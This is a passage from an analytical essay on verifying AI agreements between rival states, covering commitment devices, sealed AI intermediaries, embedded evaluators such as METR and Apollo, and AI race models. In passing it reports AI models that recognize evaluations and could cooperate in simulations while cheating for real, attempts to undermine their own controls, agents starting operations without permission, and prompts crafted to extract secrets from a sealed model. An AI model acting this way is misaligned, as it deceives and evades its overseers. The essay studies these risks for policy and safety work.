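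Suppose A thinks B is as likely to be weak as strong, and so demands 0.7. A strong B could avoid conflict by admitting inspectors, who would confirm its strength but also learn where the site is. A would lower its demand to 0.4, leaving B with 0.6, but would then raid the site and reduce B's payoff to 0.3. B expects 0.6 from conflict, so it keeps the inspectors out and the two sides fight. Unraveling fails even though the inspection is free and accurate.

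Suppose an intermediary sees everything but reports only whether B is "weak" or "strong". After a verdict of "strong", A demands 0.4 and B accepts, which gives A more than the 0.2 it would have got from conflict. A still does not know which site to raid.

The strong B still only breaks even. A could give it a reason to take part by promising to demand only 0.3 after a verdict of "strong", and both sides would then gain. B would risk little by believing this promise, because if A broke it and demanded 0.4, B would still get as much as it expected from conflict.

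The verdict solves the problem here because B's strength and the location of its weak point are separate facts. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that partial disclosure is enough only under certain conditions. For example, if A needed to know where the weak point is to judge B's strength, it could rely on the verdict only by trusting the intermediary's judgment completely.

### Disclosing only to a rival that has made the same commitment

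DiGiovanni and Clifton's own remedy uses no intermediary. Each side submits a commitment device, a rule that determines what that side reveals and does based on the other side's device. B's device reveals everything if A's device is bound to offer agreed terms, leave the weak point alone and make its own disclosures. Otherwise B's device reveals nothing and B fights.

Suppose the agreed terms give A 0.6 if B is weak and 0.3 if B is strong. A mediator could not offer these terms, because a weak B would claim to be strong and get 0.7 instead of 0.4. With the devices, any disclosure is verifiably true, so B can only disclose the truth or refuse to disclose, which leads to conflict.

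Under their theorem, any number of parties can sustain any feasible outcome that gives every type of every party at least that party's minimum, including outcomes that waste nothing. A party's minimum is the most it could expect if the others punished it as harshly as they could while keeping their own secrets from it. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges, without verifiable disclosure, also required the outcome to be incentive compatible, the same restriction that limits a mediator.

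To prove it, DiGiovanni and Clifton give each party a device that discloses and cooperates only if everyone else has submitted the agreed device. If B alone submits a different one, A's device discloses nothing to B and carries out the punishment. B then cannot expect more than its minimum, and the agreed outcome already gave it at least that much, so it gains nothing by switching. Each device checks which device the other side submitted, not what that device will decide, so neither has to wait for the other's decision.

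This builds on program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that can read each other's code. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz applied it to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. A player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and betrays otherwise. If both submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one.

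The weakness is that two programs written with the same intentions but slightly different code would fail to cooperate. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability ε whatever happens, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its decision. Without the random chance of cooperating, two such programs would simulate each other forever. If ε is 1 percent, they stop after about 100 steps on average.

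DiGiovanni and Clifton extend Oesterheld's program to private information, so that a party can disclose its secrets to any program that would disclose and cooperate in return. The chance of unconditional cooperation makes the program slightly exploitable. A cheater can gain at most

δ = u[(1 − ε)^−2 − 1]

where u is the highest payoff anyone can get in the game. If ε is 1 percent, δ is about 2 percent of u. The programs also must not be able to tell a simulation from the real decision, or one could cooperate in simulations and cheat when it counted. Testers face the same difficulty with AI models that recognize an evaluation.

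The theorem's assumptions are hard to meet. Each side would have to prove that the code it shows really governs its conduct, and sharing the code might expose secrets stored in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the secrets in a separate module. Alternatively, copies of two AI agents could read each other's code inside a sealed box, which would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything the other side had refused to disclose. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor current AI systems have the transparency and the power to commit that the theorem requires.

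A state that could bind itself this firmly would also have solved the commitment problem, because its rival could believe a promise not to exploit a future lead. A verdict on strength requires less commitment, because A does not have to promise to leave the weak point alone if A never learns where it is.

### A sealed model as the intermediary

In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose an AI intermediary that, unlike a human inspector, would not remember what it sees. The parties agree on a model, its instructions, the data it may read and the answers it may give. They then enter their private information into the model in a sealed environment, receive the answer and erase everything else.

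In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores private user data insecurely, but the company will not hand over its code. The two agree on a model and a question, and the model can answer only "YES" or "NO". For the reference agreement, the question could be whether a country's records contain an undeclared training run above the limit.

The arrangement works only if the model keeps no memory between uses, if nobody can change how information enters or leaves, and if the model is good enough at the task. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a model built into a chip. The parties could X-ray the chip to compare it with its blueprints, block its radio signals with a metal cage, and switch off the power to clear its memory.

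Cryptographic methods can already compute some answers from secret inputs without a trusted party. In the standard example, two millionaires find out who is richer without revealing their wealth. These methods have mathematical proofs of security, but they require a precisely defined question and take a great deal of computing power for large computations. A language model can read contracts, code and maintenance records, but the parties have no comparable proof that it will answer correctly or keep their secrets.

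Shumailov and colleagues ran one small test of the idea. They generated a thousand random networks with colored points and asked Gemini 1.5 Flash whether every connected pair in each network had different colors. It was right only 35 percent of the time. When it approved a coloring it was usually correct, but it approved only 14 percent of the correct ones. The model dates from 2024, so the test is a poor guide to current models' abilities. Gemini did better at writing a program to check the coloring, which suggests that a sealed model should hand precise calculations to ordinary software.

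Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe the first working version. They ran open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 that isolate a program from the computer's owner. A cleverly worded question could still get the model to reveal secrets in its answer, so they trained the models to resist such questions and used a second model to check each answer and rewrite any that leaked. They also made every answer take the same time to produce, because longer answers normally take longer, and the difference could reveal, for example, how many items two secret lists had in common.

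Duddu and He report that the system leaked almost nothing, even under attack, and that the models lost less than 6 percentage points on unrelated tests. But the secrets were names and similar details that an automatic tool had marked in public texts, and a country's military secrets are harder to list in advance. Restricting the model's answer to "compliant" or "not compliant" would avoid much of this problem, because it leaves the model little room to reveal anything.

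The experiment also left out physical attacks on the hardware, such as measuring a chip's power use, and assumed that everyone trusts the chip's manufacturer. China might not trust American chips with its secrets, whatever the software did. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) thinks existing sealed hardware is probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because it wasn't designed to withstand a determined attack by a great power.

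As a remedy, Harack suggests a data center that both sides guard. A country would run its computations at home on hardware that produces digital fingerprints of the data without revealing it. The country would later bring the data to the shared site, where the fingerprints would show whether it had altered anything. Software that both sides had inspected would then check the data and release only the result.

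The country doing the checking may have secrets too. A test for knowledge of biological weapons can contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that saw the questions could train its model to pass. Harack reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a way to protect both sides. They inspected the code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organization. These organizations were cooperating, and hostile states would find this harder.

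### Whether the sealed model knows the truth

Duddu and He's system can certify which model ran and which files it read, but not that the files are true. If B submits a doctored training log, the sealed model will still give a confidential and verifiable answer, but that answer will be based on false data. B has the same reasons to lie as before.

The same limit applies when a language model negotiates. Two AI companies could each describe, in ordinary language, the pause they would accept and the exceptions they would need. A sealed model could look for terms that suited both and erase everything if it found none, so that a failed negotiation revealed little. It could handle conditions too complicated for a cryptographic protocol. But each company would still have reason to exaggerate its demands. In the earlier example, even a perfect negotiator could not reduce the chance of conflict below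 4 percent without evidence of B's strength.

To act as a verifier, the model needs evidence from a source that B does not control. That source affects whether B's claim can be verified with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that such a proof is in general impossible when the claim depends on an outside judgment or experiment.

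One illustration is a company that has designed a drug molecule and wants to prove that it passes a series of laboratory tests without revealing its structure. A dishonest company could invent a molecule and pretend that it had passed, sending messages that look exactly like an honest company's. The buyer could catch the lie only by having the laboratory test that molecule. The buyer would need to know the structure to ask for the test, so a buyer who cannot be fooled learns the secret.

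The problem goes away if the laboratory signs its results with a digital signature that nobody can forge. The company can then prove that it holds signed results showing that the molecule passed, and reveal nothing more. But the laboratory sees the molecule, and everyone has to trust it to sign only genuine results.

Under the reference agreement, tamper-resistant meters on the chips could sign a record of the computation used, and a proof could show that no undeclared run exceeded the limit. Whether a model is dangerous is more like the question about the molecule. It depends on experiments and expert judgment, so someone trustworthy would have to see the model.

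### Inspectors who already work inside AI companies

In 2026 such intermediaries are mainly people, such as the METR staff to whom Anthropic has given ongoing access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see such material and publish their conclusions. An intermediary for the reference agreement would also need information about computing.

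According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood"* (Syzov, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow, preset categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal is justified, without revealing what was removed.

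METR's work in October shows what such access can add. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed as a best guess, but examples withheld from the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training.

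A one-word verdict of "low risk" would have left out this reasoning, which matters because models are becoming more capable. The parties to an agreement could ask for the main reason along with the verdict, or require a new verdict whenever a more capable model appeared.

A threshold can also conceal too much. In August Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version. The private version also called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Similarly, a verdict of "compliant" would not distinguish a country that stayed far below a cap on computation from one that stopped just short of it.

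Outsiders who receive only METR's conclusions have to trust METR. In November a British parliamentary committee asked about the passages removed from METR's report on research at Anthropic. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to supply them because they could help other developers move faster, but accepted that withholding them makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic would probably refuse a rival government too.

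OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced narrower agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined task. Before publication, OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

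OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the pilot but argued that it did not meet Altman's pledge. Apollo did secure the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This right would be valuable in an agreement between rivals, because a government that knows what the inspectors could not see can decide how far to rely on their verdict.

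None of these evaluators works for a rival, but METR has handled the secrets of several competitors at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR direct access to nonpublic information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that the companies' internal AI agents could plausibly start small operations without permission, but could not make them very hard to stop. However, the four companies were cooperating on a safety study, and none risked losing a treaty over what METR reported.

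### How reliable the verdict has to be

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to the company to be a real check, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to give up the audit. METR's criticism of Anthropic's monitoring in October suggests that these ties did not silence it. But Anthropic could end the arrangement, so a rival could not count on METR being there when a violation occurred.

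An imperfect verdict can still prevent conflict. Suppose an intermediary always recognizes a strong B but sometimes reports a weak one as strong. If A thinks the two types are equally likely, it will make the milder demand after a verdict of "strong" as long as the intermediary reports no more than two-thirds of weak Bs as strong. If A starts out 80 percent sure that B is weak, that limit falls to one in six. The intermediary therefore has to be more independent when a government is more suspicious of its rival.

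These error rates have to hold even when a party is trying to cheat. The parties need to protect the evidence, the sealed model and the hardware from tampering, since a forged record can lead an honest intermediary to report a false verdict. They also have to limit repeated questions, because ten yes-or-no answers can be enough to pick out one possibility from 1,024. If the inspectors, human or AI, are less capable than the system they inspect, the system may be able to hide what they are looking for.

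## What happens to a race when capabilities become known

An accurate report on a rival's strength can prevent conflict when two sides are bargaining over terms, but it can make them take more risks if they are racing without an agreement. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) derives the risk-taking result from a short mathematical model. Later work has narrowed this result considerably, but it still affects what an intermediary should report and when.

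### A leader is only as careful as its lead allows

In the model, teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest performance wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, it causes a disaster for everyone.

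A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − η, where η is enmity. At enmity 0 a team does not care who wins, and at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability exceeds the laggard's by L. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only with a safety level below s − L, so overtaking is worth at most s − L to the laggard. Staying behind is worth (1 − η)s. The laggard therefore stays behind if

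s − L ≤ (1 − η)s, which means s ≤ L/η

The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it chooses L/η, or 1 if its lead is larger than η. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. At enmity 0.5 it produces these results:

| Lead | Leader's safety | Laggard gets by staying behind | Laggard gets by overtaking | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 80 percent |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 20 percent |
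| 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

If the leader had a lead of 0.1 and chose a safety level of 0.5, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.4. That is better for the laggard than the 0.25 it would get by staying behind. So the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.2, even though it is ahead and would rather be careful.

### Three states of knowledge

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, and each capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, a team with capability x chooses safety x/(1 + η), up to 1. Strong teams take more precautions because they expect to be ahead, while weak teams take more risk to catch up. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose μ/2η, up to 1.

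A larger μ means that skill matters more, because a team that drops every precaution adds at most 1 to its performance. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 56 percent | 42 percent |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 8 percent | 16 percent |
| 1 | 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
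| 1 | 2 | 0 | 33 percent | 42 percent |

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a race is always safest when developers know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. They call knowledge of capabilities an information hazard, meaning true information that does harm when people learn it. They add that AI researchers in 2013 were close to knowing nothing, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers today still cannot fully measure their own models, but they know far more than researchers did then, and verification cannot remove that knowledge.

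At enmity 0.5, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if μ is above about 1.67, so the comparison is less one-sided than the paper's abstract suggests. When capabilities are private, a careless team wins only if both teams are weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/μ². When capabilities are public, the winner is careless if the two teams are close in capability, and the chance of that falls only as 1/μ.

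### When the better performer can lose

The 2013 model assumes that the team with the higher performance always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this with a contest function, a formula that turns a lead in performance into a chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1 / [1 + exp(−m × lead in performance)]

The number m measures how decisive a performance lead is in the race. If m is 0, each side has an even chance of winning whatever anyone does. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning if m is 5 and an 88 percent chance if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low for a new technology that requires a wide search for ideas, and high when developers are improving something that already works.

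The effect is easiest to see when two rivals know they are exactly equal. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth ηs to it, so the cut gains it mεηs/4. But it also had an even chance of winning anyway, and would then win with slightly less safety, which costs it ε/2. The two effects balance when

s = 2/mη

At enmity 0.5, equal rivals take every precaution as long as m is 4 or less. At 20 they choose a safety level of only 0.2. Solving the model for unequal rivals who know each other's capability gives these chances of disaster at the same enmity:

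| Known lead in capability | m = 5 | m = 20 | Better performer always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 percent | 80 percent | 100 percent |
| 0.1 | 19 percent | 75 percent | 80 percent |
| 0.4 | 6 percent | 34 percent | 20 percent |

So rivals take fewer risks when they learn that they are far apart and more when they learn that they are close, but the second effect is small unless the race is decisive. The bottom row also shows, unexpectedly, that with a lead of 0.4 the race is more dangerous at m = 20 than when the better performer always wins. This is because a laggard who might win by luck keeps taking risks and sometimes wins.

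### Why this revises the earlier warning

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when capabilities are private or unknown, disaster never becomes less likely as decisiveness rises. When capabilities are public, they prove only that disaster is more likely at very high decisiveness than at very low decisiveness. They also prove that disaster is never more likely when capabilities are unknown than when they are private. Whether disaster is less likely with public capabilities than with private ones depends on m.

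In the main computed example, enmity is 0.9 and μ is 1.44. Private knowledge is more dangerous when decisiveness is below about 6, and public knowledge is more dangerous above that. At a decisiveness of 6, the race is already fairly predictable. The average gap between two capabilities in this example is 0.48, which would give the stronger side a 95 percent chance of winning if both sides were equally careful.

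When rivals know they are closely matched, a small improvement in performance is worth most to them if it settles the race, so they quickly lose interest in cutting corners as luck begins to matter. When capabilities are secret, a weak state does not know how its rival compares, and its incentive to gamble fades more slowly. If luck plays a large enough part, the gambles weak states take under secrecy do more damage than the corner-cutting of rivals who know they are close.

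Even with these numbers, the public case is not much worse if the better performer always wins, since the 2013 formulas then give both cases a 49 percent risk. In a summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager observe that leading AI laboratories published their capability results and still invested significantly in safety, which the 2013 model would not predict. They also warn against relying heavily on any one model, including their own.

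The race is more dangerous in an extension of the model where the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Each side then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer of them. In the example above, if nobody knows any capability and the better performer always wins, the chance of disaster is 20 percent when only the winner's safety matters and 56 percent when both sides' safety matters equally. The second figure may be closer to the real situation in AI, because a developer that is behind also runs dangerous experiments.

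### Missiles, satellites and bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their four combinations of knowledge and distance with historical races.

| | Small gap with a capable leader | Large gap with a capable leader |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear program | High risk: the race for intercontinental missiles |
| Capabilities public | High risk: the space race | Low risk: the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

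In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 the Americans had learned that the Soviets had 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with 40 American ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the buildup. But the United States kept building after it learned that it was far ahead, and had more than a thousand of these missiles by 1965.

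The other cases are also imperfect comparisons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty includes inspections and rewards for members, so its success doesn't show what information alone can do. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 led President Eisenhower to speed up a neglected satellite program, and the first American satellite followed four months later. That supports the claim that a narrow, publicly known gap makes the trailing side hurry, but hurrying to launch a satellite endangered few people.

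The best evidence on decisiveness comes from the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, American and British officials were much more certain that a bomb would work. Funding rose steeply, and the project later carried out its first test even though some scientists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A race can become more decisive as it goes on, so a disclosure policy that was safe at the start may become unsafe.

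### Which case fits AI in 2026

Several American developers know that they are close to one another in capability. In May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta scored within about 4 points of one another on Epoch AI's capability index, with overlapping margins of error. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that gap is less than four months of progress.

The gap between the United States and China is wider, but its size depends on the measure. Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the difference in performance at 2.7 percent, as Caixin Global (2026) reports. The state newspaper's article *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) puts it at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. Differences in test scores do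 not measure how long the laggard needs to catch up.

Even a gap measured in months depends on which models one matches, because developers release models at intervals and two models rarely have the same score, as the blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Since January 2026, the best models with freely downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, but dividing 8 points by the yearly trend would give almost seven months.

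These scores also cover only the capabilities that developers have shown. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models an AI race in which rivals observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay, when the firm deploys them. AI in 2026 therefore mixes the public and private cases. Rivals know roughly how their released models compare, but may know little about the unreleased ones that would matter most in a close race.

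Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI, and the evidence is mixed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar contest curve and assumes a level of technological uncertainty. If AI speeds up its own development, as Rendall and colleagues expect, a small lead could grow, and decisiveness would be high. The frontier's steady rise since late 2024 also looks more like the improvement of a working technology than a wide search for ideas. But an industry-wide trend can be predictable even if nobody knows which company will be ahead next year.

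In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype about language models, because surveyed experts thought transformative AI was decades away. That forecast is less reassuring since Anthropic's FrontierMath results jumped in 2026. On balance, the American companies look closest to the dangerous case, since they know the gap between them is small and have growing reason to think a small lead will matter. Between the United States and China the gap is larger, the hidden part matters more, and it is harder to say which kind of knowledge is safer.

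Enmity could also stop a large capability gap from making a race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that if the rivalry is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier version of the model in which a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. Rendall and colleagues think officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival.

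An experiment gives some support to the worry about laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants in a game where each unsafe round of development moved a player 1.5 steps and each safe round moved them one. Unsafe rounds also raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players tended to copy an opponent's unsafe move.

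These patterns come from exploratory analysis, after the experiment failed to confirm its preregistered predictions, and the effect of being ahead was statistically weak. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk. The experiment did not compare players who could see the score with players who could not, so it cannot show whether hiding the score would have helped. It does suggest that people who see themselves falling behind may not relax as the model predicts.

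### What to verify

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied "I think so", and Amodei agreed. For two people in this position, knowing whether the other has stopped matters more than knowing who is ahead.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their technology until each stops for good. The risk of disaster lasts as long as either is still pushing the frontier forward. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each trusts the other to act rationally, then under the model's conditions neither goes beyond a certain level of technology. If they learn of a stop too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain, because a firm that stopped first would fall behind while its rival kept going unaware. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed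 of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes this as hidden capabilities making it harder to keep a slower pace, although in the model a firm needs to see its rival's decision to stop.

Faster monitoring can backfire when trust is very low. If a firm doubts that its rival will ever stop, it has more reason to wait for confirmation that the rival has stopped when that news would arrive quickly, and the rival may be waiting too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at about 8 percent. As detection speeds up, the equilibrium in which both firms stop together disappears, and stopping before the rival becomes worthwhile only once detection is much faster. The problem disappears in that example once each firm puts the chance above roughly 12 percent.

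Verifying precautions would also reduce the harm from knowing who is ahead. In the earlier case with enmity 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader chose safety 0.2. If an agreement held both teams to a safety level of at least 0.5, the leader could choose 0.6, more than the agreement required, and the laggard still could not overtake it. The chance of disaster would fall from 80 percent to 40 percent. An intermediary would have to measure precautions, which is harder than counting computation.

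The reference agreement requires a verdict on conduct, which answers a question like Fudenberg and Koh's and need not reveal who is ahead. But the parties could still race through the declared runs that the agreement allows. The intermediary should therefore withhold the size of each declared run and the scores of the resulting models unless the parties have also agreed on a ceiling or minimum precautions.

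### How coarsely to report capability, and when

An intermediary cannot keep only the benefits of disclosure by announcing large gaps and staying silent about small ones. With enmity 0.5 and μ at 1, a quarter of pairs are far enough apart for the leader to take every precaution. If the intermediary announced only those gaps, the other pairs would infer from its silence that they were closer, much as buyers draw conclusions from a seller's silence. The intermediary would therefore have to follow the same reporting rule whatever it found.

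Precise scores can also mislead while measurement is poor. Two governments might start cutting corners because their scores show a tie that does not exist, or they might miss a real one. A broad category better reflects how uncertain the evidence is, although "within a year of each other" could still alarm a leading government that had thought it was two years ahead.

Before rivals agree on a limit, the case for reporting capability is strongest when one side wrongly believes it is far behind and luck still plays a large part in the race. It is weakest when the rivals are close and both expect a small lead to be decisive. A government that does not know which situation it is in should try to agree on a limit, or at least on minimum precautions, before anyone publishes a comparison of unreleased models.

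This conflicts with the bargaining example, in which A could not make a suitable offer until it learned whether B was weak or strong. A sealed model could propose terms without disclosing its evidence, but a laggard that received harsh terms could still guess that it was far behind. The parties could limit this by agreeing in advance on a short list of possible terms, so that each proposal would fit a wide range of capabilities.

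## Whether the leader and the laggard would both accept verification

Both sides have to agree to inspection, however well an intermediary protects their secrets. A leader that accepts a verified cap gives up part of its lead, because it can no longer use all of its chips, and inspectors may learn how it trains its models. In return it gets a safer race and a warning if the laggard starts a large undeclared training run. The laggard gains time and some reassurance that the leader is not about to build a lead it cannot close. But the cap may keep the laggard in second place, and the inspection may show that it is weaker than the leader thought.

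### How much each side could give up

Suppose the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning a race. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth nothing, and a catastrophe lowers each side's payoff by 1. An agreement would remove the danger of catastrophe but could change each side's chance of ending up ahead.

| Chance that racing ends in catastrophe | Lowest chance of winning the leader would accept | Lowest chance of winning the laggard would accept |
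|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 44 percent | 0 |
| 2 percent | 76 percent | 18 percent |

At a 20 percent risk, the leader expects 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.44 from racing, so it would sign even if the agreement cut its chance of winning nearly in half. The laggard expects a loss from racing and would accept permanent second place. At a 2 percent risk, the two sides have only about 6 percentage points to bargain over. The leader would refuse if inspections exposed enough of its methods to cut its chance of winning from 80 to 75 percent.

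The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If the leader puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2 percent and the laggard puts it at 20 percent, a deal is still possible, but the leader can demand almost everything. Admitting how much it fears a catastrophe therefore weakens a government's bargaining position, which gives it a reason to sound less worried than it is.

### Paying the laggard in technology

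The leader could also offer the laggard something for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader offers knowledge. In each period, two states choose whether to do research, which may produce a useful discovery and may cause an accident that harms both states. Nobody knows in advance which discovery will turn out to be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race, rewards the winner in every later period and harms the loser.

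Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard resumes research, the deal ends for good and both race.

The leader is then sure to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gives up its chance to be first but receives a growing stock of tested technology, without paying for the research or repeating the leader's accidents.

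### Why cash can fail where sharing works

A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. With regular payments, the leader could stop paying if the laggard cheated, but the gap between them would keep growing while the payments continued.

Suppose the laggard would drop out on its own once it was five discoveries behind. At that point, the leader would have no reason to keep paying it. A laggard that is four behind knows that the leader's next discovery will end the payments, so it starts racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and stops paying at four, which gives the laggard a reason to race at three. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, back to the first day, so the two never make the deal.

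Sharing knowledge avoids this because the gap does not grow. A laggard that could credibly threaten to race at the start can still do so years later, and that threat keeps the leader sharing. Stafford and Trager find that sharing succeeds where cash fails when useful discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far off. In other cases only cash works.

Selling a laggard access to models over the internet, without revealing how they work, is more like giving it cash than sharing the technology. The laggard benefits from the technology but falls further behind in knowledge, so its threat to race weakens.

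### Why the gap can be too small or too large

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, where winning the race yields 1 per period and losing it yields −4, the leader and the laggard both accept the bargain only if the gap between them is exactly two discoveries. If the gap is one, the laggard refuses because it has a good chance of winning. If the gap is three or more, the leader refuses because it is unlikely to lose.

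In this example, a distant laggard would keep researching even with no hope of winning. Each discovery that it catches up on brings it 0.45 in every later period, which is worth 8.55 after discounting. A period of research produces a discovery 40 percent of the time, so it is worth 3.42. It costs only 1.25, including the expected harm to the laggard from its own accidents. The leader keeps 8.55 for itself whenever it withholds a discovery, and it will give that up to hold off a close rival but not a distant one.

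If useful discoveries bring in less, a laggard far enough behind drops out, so a wide gap prevents a race. A wide gap can also allow sharing if accidents would do enough damage, because the leader then wants the laggard to stop its research even if the laggard has little chance of winning. If useful discoveries bring in too much, no deal is possible, whatever the size of the gap.

Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach. If losing the race meant a loss of 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader would never offer it.

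### A bargain with poor monitoring

Stafford and Trager test the bargain in two more versions, each with one side unable to check on the other. In one, the laggard can do research in secret, but using what it finds would expose it, and so would an accident. If the breakthrough is likely to take a long time, or accidents are common or damaging, the laggard does better by keeping the deal. For some parameter values, it would do better even if nobody could catch it cheating, because cheating would mean paying for discoveries that it will soon get for free.

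In the other version, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered. They agree that the leader will share one discovery at fixed intervals. This can work too, but the deal may fail through bad luck. If the leader finds nothing for a long time, it runs out of discoveries to share, and the laggard cannot tell whether the leader is cheating.

These results show that this kind of bargain doesn't require perfect monitoring, but Stafford and Trager expect that states would often still need to detect large-scale cheating.

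### From nuclear power to AI

Stafford and Trager use the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical case. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them, and American intelligence had judged several of them able to build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers then added a duty to share civilian nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the final text in June 1968. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so.

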